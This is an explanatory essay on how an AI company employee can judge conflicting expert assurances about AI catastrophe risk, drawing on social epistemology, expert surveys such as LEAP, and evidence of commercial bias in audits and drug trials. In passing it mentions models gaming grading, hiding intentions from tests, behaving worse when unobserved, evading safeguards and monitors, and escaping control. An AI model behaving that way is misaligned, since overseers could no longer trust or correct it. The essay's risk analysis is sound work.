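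The criteria are easier to apply to global warming because the specialists overwhelmingly agree. They can distinguish a climate scientist from a commentator with no training, but they help much less when eminent researchers disagree with each other, as they do about AI catastrophe. Levy points out that people with excellent credentials have defended bad causes. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaigners who spread doubt about climate science.

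The engineer can learn things about her colleagues that a web search would miss, such as who designed the tests and whom other specialists consult when a result looks wrong. These informal rankings come from people who have watched the experts work, though they all have the same employer. She should also check what a credential was awarded for, because a prize for making models more capable is weak evidence of skill at estimating the chance that they will cause a disaster.

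### Interests and biases

A conflict of interest is a stake in the answer that could bias what an expert believes or says. Goldman holds that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the rival is, and nothing else to go on, she may trust the rival more. An expert can be biased without lying. A witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire has a reason to testify strongly even if she believes everything she says. Goldman cites evidence that the conclusions of drug studies vary with who sponsors them.

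An employee will know whether the safety team's members hold shares, and may know whether their bonuses depend on the launch date. She should ask similar questions about the critics, who may depend on donors worried about AI or have built their reputations on warnings. Levy shows how hard this comparison can be with the example of climate sceptics, who answer the charge that industry pays them by saying that climate scientists depend on grants and want prestige. He thinks a novice who is really in doubt can't measure how much the distorting pressures on the two sides differ, though he doesn't claim they are the same.

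A bias that affects a whole field is even harder to detect, because the other experts a novice might consult will share it. Goldman's example is a research community that routinely exaggerates the strength of its evidence to improve its chances of funding. In AI, outside testers depend on the companies for access, which could create a similar bias that comparing testers would not reveal.

### Track records

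Goldman thinks that past success may be a novice's best evidence, because novices can sometimes check a claim later that only experts could assess when it was made. In 2000 only specialists could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right must have some special knowledge or method, even if the novice doesn't know what it is. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there were many possible answers, as there are when a doctor picks a drug that works. Experts with proven records can also vouch for others, including people they have trained.

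Nobody has a record of this kind on AI catastrophe, because none has happened, and each safe year is only weak evidence about which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If the year passes safely, the likelihood ratio in favour of the more optimistic expert is 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1. An engineer who had trusted them equally would now favour the optimist by only about 52% to 48%. A catastrophe would favour the pessimist by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

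The experts could, however, make predictions about related events that the engineer will be able to check. Before a launch, she could ask each of them for the probability that

- outside testers will get round the model's safeguards within a month;
- the company's monitoring software will catch at least nine in ten of the sabotage attempts that testers plant;
- the next model will pass a stated threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities.

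She could then score the answers. Huang's *Track Records* uses a version of the Brier score in which a forecast earns 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If testers get round the safeguards, an expert who gave this a 10% chance scores 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and one who gave it 70% scores 0.91. A single forecast proves little, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, but a few dozen would begin to show a difference between the experts.

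These scores are useful only if predicting the nearby events takes the same skill as estimating the danger. Someone could be excellent at predicting test results and poor at judging whether a model has hidden goals. The best questions are those where the experts' accounts of the danger lead to different predictions. If the outside researcher believes that models behave worse when they think nobody is watching, and the safety team doesn't, both can forecast the result of an experiment that varies whether models think they are being watched.

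Even a good outcome can be hard to interpret. Levy observes that if your new brake pads work well, you know your mechanic can fit them, but he may have been wrong that you needed them. Likewise, an uneventful launch doesn't show that a safeguard was necessary or that it would have worked in an emergency.

Huang found a risk in relying on track records when she simulated scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin and combined her results with the average opinion of the colleagues with the best public track records. Under plausible conditions, they ended up with less accurate beliefs than scientists who ranked one another in the same way but formed their opinions only from their own tosses. Recognition within the group also became a poorer guide to who was accurate. Huang attributes this to the group converging too early on the opinions of a few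 people. The model leaves out most of what real scientists do, but it gives the engineer a reason to collect the experts' forecasts before they see one another's.

### Levy's case against choosing

Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria and that the criteria are appropriate, but he thinks they fail in the persistent disputes where a novice most needs them, because applying them takes the expertise she lacks. To dismiss a consensus as groupthink, for example, she would have to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another. A biologist can reasonably accept evolutionary theory partly on trust, and the right amount of trust varies by field. Levy adds that when a track record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute.

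Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who judges a question outside their own field. Someone who understands how viruses evolve is typically a poor judge of whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its costs. A person with no relevant expertise should expect to do at least as badly, so Levy thinks that reaching an opinion by judging between experts undermines her justification for holding it. He thinks the criteria only extend a person's trust from sources she already trusts to new ones, which works well if she trusted the right sources to begin with.

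This should worry an employee. If the engineer starts by trusting her colleagues, she will tend to trust the experts they recommend, and someone who starts at a campaign group could reach the opposite conclusion the same way. But Levy overstates his case, because the engineer can understand some of the relevant evidence without expertise in AI safety. She can discover that ten reviewers all relied on one report, that the outside researcher never had access to the final model, or that an expert refuses to make forecasts she could check. Facts like these should shift her confidence, even if they don't settle who is right. Goldman asked only whether a novice could be justified in trusting one expert more than the other, and he called his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

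### When the disagreement remains

If the engineer looks into all of this and still can't clearly favour one expert, she could follow the majority, average the experts' probability estimates, suspend judgement, or assess the arguments herself.

Following the majority is sensible if the experts on each side are about equally reliable and independent, but it can go badly wrong otherwise. Suppose ten colleagues repeat another colleague's report, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, and one independent reviewer disagrees. If the reviewer's dissent is equally strong evidence against the claim, the engineer should return to even odds, although the vote is eleven to one. A second independent dissenter of the same quality would lower her probability to 25%. Goldman says he would not advise a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs to side with creationists, even if they outnumbered evolutionary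 scientists.

Averaging gives both experts some influence. If the safety team puts the risk at 1% and the outside researcher puts it at 30%, the ordinary average is 15.5%. Another way to average is to multiply the two experts' odds together and take the square root, which gives a probability of about 6%. Theorists disagree about which method is best.

Any simple average also ignores where the opinions came from. If two experts start from even odds and each reach 75% on independent evidence, their average is 75%, but their combined evidence supports 90%. If one had copied the other, 75% would be right. Goldman makes a related objection to Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner's 1981 model, which gives positive weight to everyone whose opinion is better than a random guess. Each of a guru's followers would therefore pull the result further towards the guru.

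Watson recommends suspending judgement when specialists in the same field disagree about the facts. Until expert opinion settles, he says, the conflicting authorities cancel one another out, and a layperson shouldn't ask other laypeople to decide between them. He distinguishes this from cases where specialists answer different questions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain's vaccination committee and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disagreed about the medical facts. The committee recommended against vaccinating children aged 12 to 15 because of uncertainty about safety, while the CDC recommended it. The British government then authorised the vaccine for broader reasons, including disruption to schools. This didn't contradict its committee, because the government was answering a different question.

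The engineer should therefore check whether her experts really disagree. The safety team may be rating only the risk their model adds, while the outside researcher is rating the risk from the whole industry. If they do disagree about the same thing, suspending judgement is honest, but she still has to decide whether to go to work tomorrow. Suspending judgement can also mean ignoring what the experts agree on. If one says 1% and the other says 30%, both think the chance is far higher than one in a million, and she can accept that without deciding between them.

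A weighted average is usually the best of these options for a novice who needs an estimate. She should first group people who rely on the same source, then give more weight to experts with better access, better records or fewer conflicts of interest. The result will be rough, and she should expect it to change as she learns more about the experts.

### An employee who is partly expert

A complete novice's worst option is to judge the arguments herself, but many employees know part of the subject because they train models, secure them or study how they work. Levy concedes that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, since a person can build on whatever both experts accept. He also warns that skills often fail to transfer to a neighbouring field, and that it can take expertise in the new field to notice the failure.

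A partly expert employee can avoid much of this danger by judging each claim in the argument separately. Suppose the safety team's argument depends on two claims: the monitoring software recorded everything the model did, and the model could not have hidden its intentions from the tests. The team puts the first at 99% and the second at 95%. If the two are unrelated, the chance that both are true is about 94%. The engineer runs the monitoring servers and knows that they often lose data. If she puts the first claim at 70% and accepts the team's figure for the second, which she has no knowledge of her own to judge, the chance falls to about 67%. This figure measures how far she can rely on the team's argument, and the model may be safe even if the argument fails.

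She can also test the experts on subjects she knows. If the outside researcher makes ten statements about training clusters and she can see that eight are wrong, she has reason to trust him less on other subjects. If all ten are right, he is probably careful, but she has learned less about whether he understands deception.

Some employees know as much about the disputed question as the experts do. Lackey sets out the argument that equals who disagree should withhold belief, because if I think you are as likely to be right as I am, I have no good reason to prefer my opinion to yours. This argument might apply to a senior researcher who disagrees with the head of safety, but only if she thinks they are equally likely to be mistaken.

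Even if she defers to him, she should be careful about what she signs. Other employees may take her signature for an independent check and so be more confident than the evidence warrants. She can prevent this by telling them which parts of the report she checked and which she took on trust.

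## How far experts disagree about AI catastrophe

Many experts agree with the outside researcher who tells the engineer that the risk is not low. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, who puts it below 1%. Surveys show where other experts fall between these two estimates. But survey organisers have asked different kinds of people different questions, so some of the difference between the surveys' headline figures does not reflect disagreement.

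### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best current figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts surveyed repeatedly since June 2025. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, counted 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Only 20 of the 339 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they looked for prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. Many of the panelists are eminent in fields that have little to do with how AI might cause a disaster.

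Wave 9 of the panel's survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counts a disaster as an AI catastrophe if AI directly causes it and more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people today) dies within five years. The experts gave one probability of such a catastrophe assuming slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and another assuming rapid progress, where by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the median forecasts that assume neither scenario.

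| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | No scenario | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The median forecast for 2100 is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Two experts could therefore agree on how dangerous a given system would be and still give very different forecasts, because only one expects such systems by 2030.

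Medians also don't show how far apart individual answers are. Murphy and colleagues measured this for the panel's first three surveys, which covered AI's abilities and uses rather than catastrophe. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

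A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI in November 2026, settled that question. An expert who had said 81% gave this outcome 2.7 times the probability of one who had said 30%, so an engineer who had trusted them equally should now favour the first by about 73% to 27%. This is only one question, and it tests foresight about what AI can do rather than the harm it might cause. But the result favours the people who expected fast progress, which the panel thinks is more dangerous.

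### Different people, different disasters

A February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on threats to humanity's survival, produced a much higher figure. The 59 respondents who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people said 70% or more.

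The summit and LEAP asked about different outcomes, so the fivefold gap between their estimates doesn't mean that these specialists think AI is five times as dangerous as the LEAP experts do. The summit question didn't mention AI, so an answer could include nuclear war or an engineered plague. It also counted a permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies, which LEAP's definition leaves out. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. However, a disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to recover would meet LEAP's definition but not the summit's. The summit's organisers also acknowledged that most people who work on existential risk have already decided that it deserves their attention.

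The threshold for a disaster matters just as much. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, but only a 2% chance of a catastrophe on the larger scale. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. These experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, compared with LEAP's 0.3% by 2030. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, however, an outcome could count as catastrophic in this study if it cost more than $100 billion, even if nobody died.

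Surveys that ask open questions can make AI researchers seem unconcerned about catastrophe. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes "our survey suggests not", based on asking more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. But someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction might still worry most about misinformation, which is already here, so the answers don't reveal what probability anyone would give. Policy questions have a similar limitation. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but a person could hold that view whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

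People's estimates can also change with how the question is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, anchoring on a suggested number and biased selection of respondents among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. In one test on members of the public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the organisers changed the wording and the example probabilities. Experts' estimates presumably shift less, but the difference between a median of 3% and one of 5% is too small to read much into.

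An older figure that still circulates comes from 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. A minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean on one version of the question to 16.2%. These answers predate three years of fast progress. The group repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* describes the results only as "coming soon".

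### A tool or an agent

Field tried to find out what lies behind the numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied, about 10%. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field found that their answers formed two clusters:

- **AI as a controllable tool.** Future systems won't have goals of their own, people can switch them off if they misbehave, and talk of catastrophe is generally overstated.
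- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** Sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control without anyone intending it, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. Since 3 is neutral, industry staff leaned slightly towards agreement. The safety researchers' average seems to come from only seven people, because all nine of their averages are exact sevenths (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7). If one of them had answered 5 instead of 1, the average would have been 2.14. Most of Field's safety researchers also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the study. The direction of the gap is believable, but the sample is too small to establish its size.

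The two clusters overlap more than their names suggest. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. An expert can think the strongest warnings are exaggerated and still want researchers to work on the risks.

### Have the unconcerned studied the arguments?

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. His main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. His abstract says that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but his data show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and the other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37%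 had heard of it, and probably more. Even so, most of these experts didn't know an argument that safety researchers treat as basic.

The fact that some experts don't know an argument doesn't show that learning it would change their minds. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong in his conclusion, which overstates it. Some of his comparisons are more striking. For example, 15% of people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of those who didn't. But people who were already worried would also be the most likely to read about the subject.

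Field ran a small experiment that could separate these possibilities. He gave each respondent one of four short texts at random: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, two other warnings about technology, or an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly moved, and he found no clear difference between the texts. But five minutes' reading is a weak test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much stronger one, in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked through it together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither moved substantially towards the other. These sceptics had heard the case at length from people who believed it, so unfamiliarity can't explain their view.

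### Did the concerned choose the field because they were worried?

The rival explanation is selection. Imagine 1,000 young researchers, 100 of whom are very worried about AI. If half of the very worried ones and 2% of the others go into safety research, the field gains 50 very worried people and 18 others. About 74% of the new safety researchers will be very worried, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

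Selection of this kind can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who came to a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered an almost identical question in 2023. The two surveys also differed in population, date and answer format, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are clearly not a random sample.

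It is less likely that worried researchers inflated the 2023 survey's results by answering it more often. AI Impacts' invitation didn't mention risk, and researchers who had thought about the issue only a little or very little gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This shows that the median didn't depend on a core of committed campaigners, but it doesn't rule out every bias, because about 85% of the people invited never replied.

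Selection also affects the range of opinion within companies. In *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (September 2026), CBS News reported a warning by a senior Anthropic researcher after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. When alarmed people resign, the remaining staff are less worried on average, and the engineer may notice their calm without realizing that the resignations contributed to it.

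Both explanations are probably partly true, but she can't tell from either who is right. A doctor who went into cancer research because her mother died of cancer can still read a scan correctly. It would count against the worried researchers if their estimates stayed high whatever the tests found, and against the sceptics if theirs never rose.

### Whose question is it?

Anyone who wants to defer to experts on AI catastrophe has to decide who counts as one. Field quotes Yampolskiy's remark that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. By the same reasoning, someone who is very good at building image-recognition systems may have no particular expertise in whether a model could deceive its testers. This is a fair objection to treating every AI researcher as an authority, but safety researchers aren't authorities on the whole question either, because the probability of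 a catastrophe also depends on how quickly AI improves and how governments respond.

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments about world events. In a 2022 tournament that used the same 10%-of-humanity threshold as LEAP, 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of about 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, while 30 AI experts gave 12%. The AI experts knew the subject better but had no comparable forecasting record. The superforecasters had earned theirs on questions that resolve far sooner than 2100. In LEAP's first three surveys, by contrast, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed.

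An expert's profession also explains little of the disagreement within LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with one another on questions about AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The computer scientists disagree among themselves, as do the economists, which makes it harder to dismiss one side as the people who don't understand the technology.

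In September 2026, the institute's median of forecasts from four leading AI models was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, more than twice its human experts' figure. These forecasts deserve some attention because a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in July. But developers train these models on human writing that very likely includes the same arguments and surveys, so the engineer shouldn't count their forecasts as four independent opinions.

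No group is expert on the whole question, but each knows something about part of it. The engineer could reasonably give the most weight to safety researchers on whether tests would catch a deceptive model, and more weight to a broad panel on how soon powerful systems will arrive.

### Named experts on opposite sides

Individuals who have studied the subject for years disagree just as plainly. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). He went further in November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as quoted by Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than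 for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

That same month Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they argue that how fast AI's effects arrive will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They want institutional reform and a society better able to withstand shocks. Narayanan also co-authored LEAP, so at least one prominent critic of the alarming forecasts has helped measure them.

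The two sides agree that AI is improving fast but disagree about what could stop a dangerous system. Slow adoption by hospitals, banks and government offices would delay many of AI's effects, but it would offer little protection against a model that escaped control inside the company that built it, since that company adopts its own models first. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could reply by pointing to what they call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Gaming a test is a much narrower achievement than taking control of a society. Both sides could make predictions about how wide that chasm is and whether it is closing.

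*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives three current or former AI company researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%, with no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Journalists have more reason to report numbers like these than a colleague's estimate of 0.5%, so these figures are not a representative sample of what company researchers think. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and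 Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities, chosen partly for the diversity of their views. They disagreed about whether AI that improves itself is likely and how dangerous it would be.

### What the division implies

None of these figures directly contradicts the safety team's rating of the next model, because they cover every developer's systems, usually for the rest of the century. Spread evenly over the years, LEAP's 5% by 2100 would be about 0.07% a year, and the summit's 25% would be about 0.4%. The team could accept either figure and still truthfully call the risk from one model low. Hubinger's 10% in a decade, or about 1% a year, is harder to reconcile with that rating, and Christiano's warning is harder still.

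The engineer can't support the team's rating by saying that experts aren't worried, because even assuming slow progress, the median LEAP expert gives a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would kill hundreds of millions of people. A critic can't tell her that experts expect disaster either, because even at the summit the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century at one in four. Since no expert consensus supports confidence in either safety or doom, the reliability of an assurance about the next model depends on the evidence for it and the people giving it.

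## How commercial interests change the weight of an assurance

An AI company's safety team, its leaders and most of its other employees gain if a launch goes ahead. Goldman includes such interests among the things a novice can check about an expert. An assurance is weak evidence when the speaker would probably have given it even if the project were dangerous, but these interests don't make it false or worthless.

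Suppose the engineer starts with a 10% probability that the next model is dangerous. Out of 1,000 projects like this one, 900 would be safe and 100 dangerous. A source with a stake in the launch might give an assurance in 95% of the safe cases and 60% of the dangerous ones, which makes 855 correct assurances and 60 false ones. An assurance from this source should lower her probability of danger from 10% to 60 ÷ 915, or about 6.6%. A disinterested source might also give an assurance in 95% of the safe cases but in only 10% of the dangerous ones, which makes 855 correct assurances and 10 false ones. Its assurance should lower her probability to 10 ÷ 865, or about 1.2%.

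These two sources treat safe projects the same way and differ only in how they would treat a dangerous one, which the engineer may never see. She would need about five independent assurances from interested sources to match one from the disinterested source. Colleagues who own shares in the same company and read the same report are not independent. If a source would give an assurance whether or not the project was safe, her estimate should stay at 10%.

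The percentages are assumptions, but research on other industries shows that commercial interests can have large effects in several ways. People with an interest may lie, or they may sincerely reason their way to the answer they want. They may choose which tests to run or publish, or pressure whoever writes the report. A company may also end up employing mostly people who honestly agree with it. The engineer may well be right that her colleagues would never lie to her, but that rules out only the lying.

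### Auditors who depend on their clients

The clearest evidence of false reporting comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where heavily polluting factories had to hire and pay private firms to audit them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with those of independent engineers who measured the same pollutants at the same places. For particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors also reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range.

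A regulator who knew that 59% of plants broke the limit would therefore have learned almost nothing from hearing that a particular plant had passed. Even if every plant that the auditors reported as over the limit really was over it, about 56% of the plants they passed were over it too. The low price of audits suggests that some auditors never took the readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000.

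Duflo and her colleagues then tried to change the auditors' incentives. They had 473 plants, and they randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant its auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the work;
- engineers re-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning;
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

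Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Many firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two, so it didn't come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't separate the effect of each one. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

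An AI company's safety team depends on its employer at least as much as those auditors depended on their clients, and outside reviewers may depend on the company for access. But everyone involved in the Gujarat audits already thought the reports unreliable, and an auditor personally lost little if a plant polluted, whereas a safety researcher who missed a real danger could lose her reputation and, in a catastrophe, her life. The auditors' readings were also easy to check by measuring again. Nobody can remeasure the probability of a catastrophe that way, so a biased risk rating is harder to expose. Individual test results are more like the pollution readings, because a second team can rerun a random sample of the tests.

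Pressure can distort opinions as well as measurements. Cain's dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean* recounts how investment banks in the 1990s recommended the shares of companies whose business they were also seeking. By the end of the decade, "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" by about 50 to 1. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it a "buy" or "strong buy". Similarly, an engineer whose company's safety team has approved almost every launch should be cautious about the team's next approval, although the team could have the same record if the company fixes problems before the final review.

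### Choosing what to test and publish

A company can also mislead people with a report in which every statement is true. If a test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time, such a model has a 20% chance of passing a single run. If the company runs four independent versions of the test and publishes only a passing result, a dangerous model's chance of a published pass rises to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. That is close to the 60% assumed for the interested source.

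Drug research offers the most evidence about the effect of commercial interests. In *Evaluation of Conflict of Interest in Economic Analyses of New Drugs Used in Oncology*, Friedberg and colleagues (1999) looked at studies of whether new cancer drugs were worth their cost. Of the studies funded by drug companies, 5% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those funded by nonprofits. Some of these researchers later moderated their conclusions after comparing analyses of six cancer drugs.

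A much larger body of evidence shows a similar but weaker effect. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often.

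The engineer is more interested in harms than in benefits, and the review is much less informative about harms. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on harms, but this figure came from only four papers. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the data are consistent with a large bias, no bias, or a bias in the opposite direction.

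Companies might also get better results because they pay for studies of better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, accounted for this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across her whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

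The trials were all double-blind, so neither the patients nor their assessors knew who was taking which drug. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had designed the trials differently in ways she could measure, such as dose, trial length or the severity of patients' illness. Most of the gap arose because sponsors were more likely to publish trials in which their own drug did well. The gap shrank when she added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, although other practices changed at around the same time.

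Someone who summarises the evidence has another chance to be selective. Scientific American's *Many Antidepressant Studies Found Tainted by Pharma Company Influence* reports that meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, were 22 times less likely to contain negative statements about a drug when they were by industry employees than when they were by unaffiliated researchers. A safety team does a similar job when it combines dozens of test results into one risk rating.

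These findings probably carry over to AI better than the Gujarat results do, since an AI company tests its own product and decides what to publish. AI tests are also less standardised than drug trials, so companies have more discretion. Outsiders can seldom supply the missing evidence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and control the data that scientists need to study their products, and pay for much of the research. But an employee may be able to see the unpublished tests. If, before testing, the safety team wrote down which tests it would run and what would count as failure, and committed to reporting every result, she can check whether it kept to that plan. If it did, she has less reason to worry about selective reporting.

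Companies choose which subjects to study as well as which results to publish. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that corporate safety research concentrates on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, and pays less attention to problems that appear afterward, such as bias. This focus partly helps the engineer, because an assurance about catastrophic risk depends heavily on alignment and testing. But she should be more careful about relying on the company's view of how a model will behave once millions of people are using it.

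### Who gets hired and who stays

A group can become biased even if none of its members is. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeat. Doctors believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Some researchers, led by Bernard Lown at Harvard, wanted to judge the drugs by whether patients lived longer. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks to measure rather than years. Drug companies funded the second group.

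Morganroth's views didn't change when he began to work with industry. But the companies' money helped researchers like him publish many papers, write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels, and their method became standard. When Winkle noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began to investigate more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large randomised trial eventually showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

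Conflicts of interest were present in this case, so Holman and Bruner built a computer model to test whether a company's choice of which scientists to fund could cause the harm on its own. In the model, 20 scientists compare two treatments, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%. Some scientists' methods happen to make the worse treatment look better than it is. A company funds only those scientists, who can then run more trials, so they have more influence on their colleagues and train more newcomers. Funding never affects how any scientist reasons, yet even a modest amount made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment. An independent funder made the problem worse if it rewarded the most productive scientists without discounting the work that industry had paid for.

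Parts of this process could occur in AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by big technology companies are cited more and are more insular in what they cite. A company's choice of whom to fund can therefore influence people it has never paid. Higher citation counts don't show that these papers are wrong, and they may well be better, since the companies can afford excellent researchers and a great deal of computing power.

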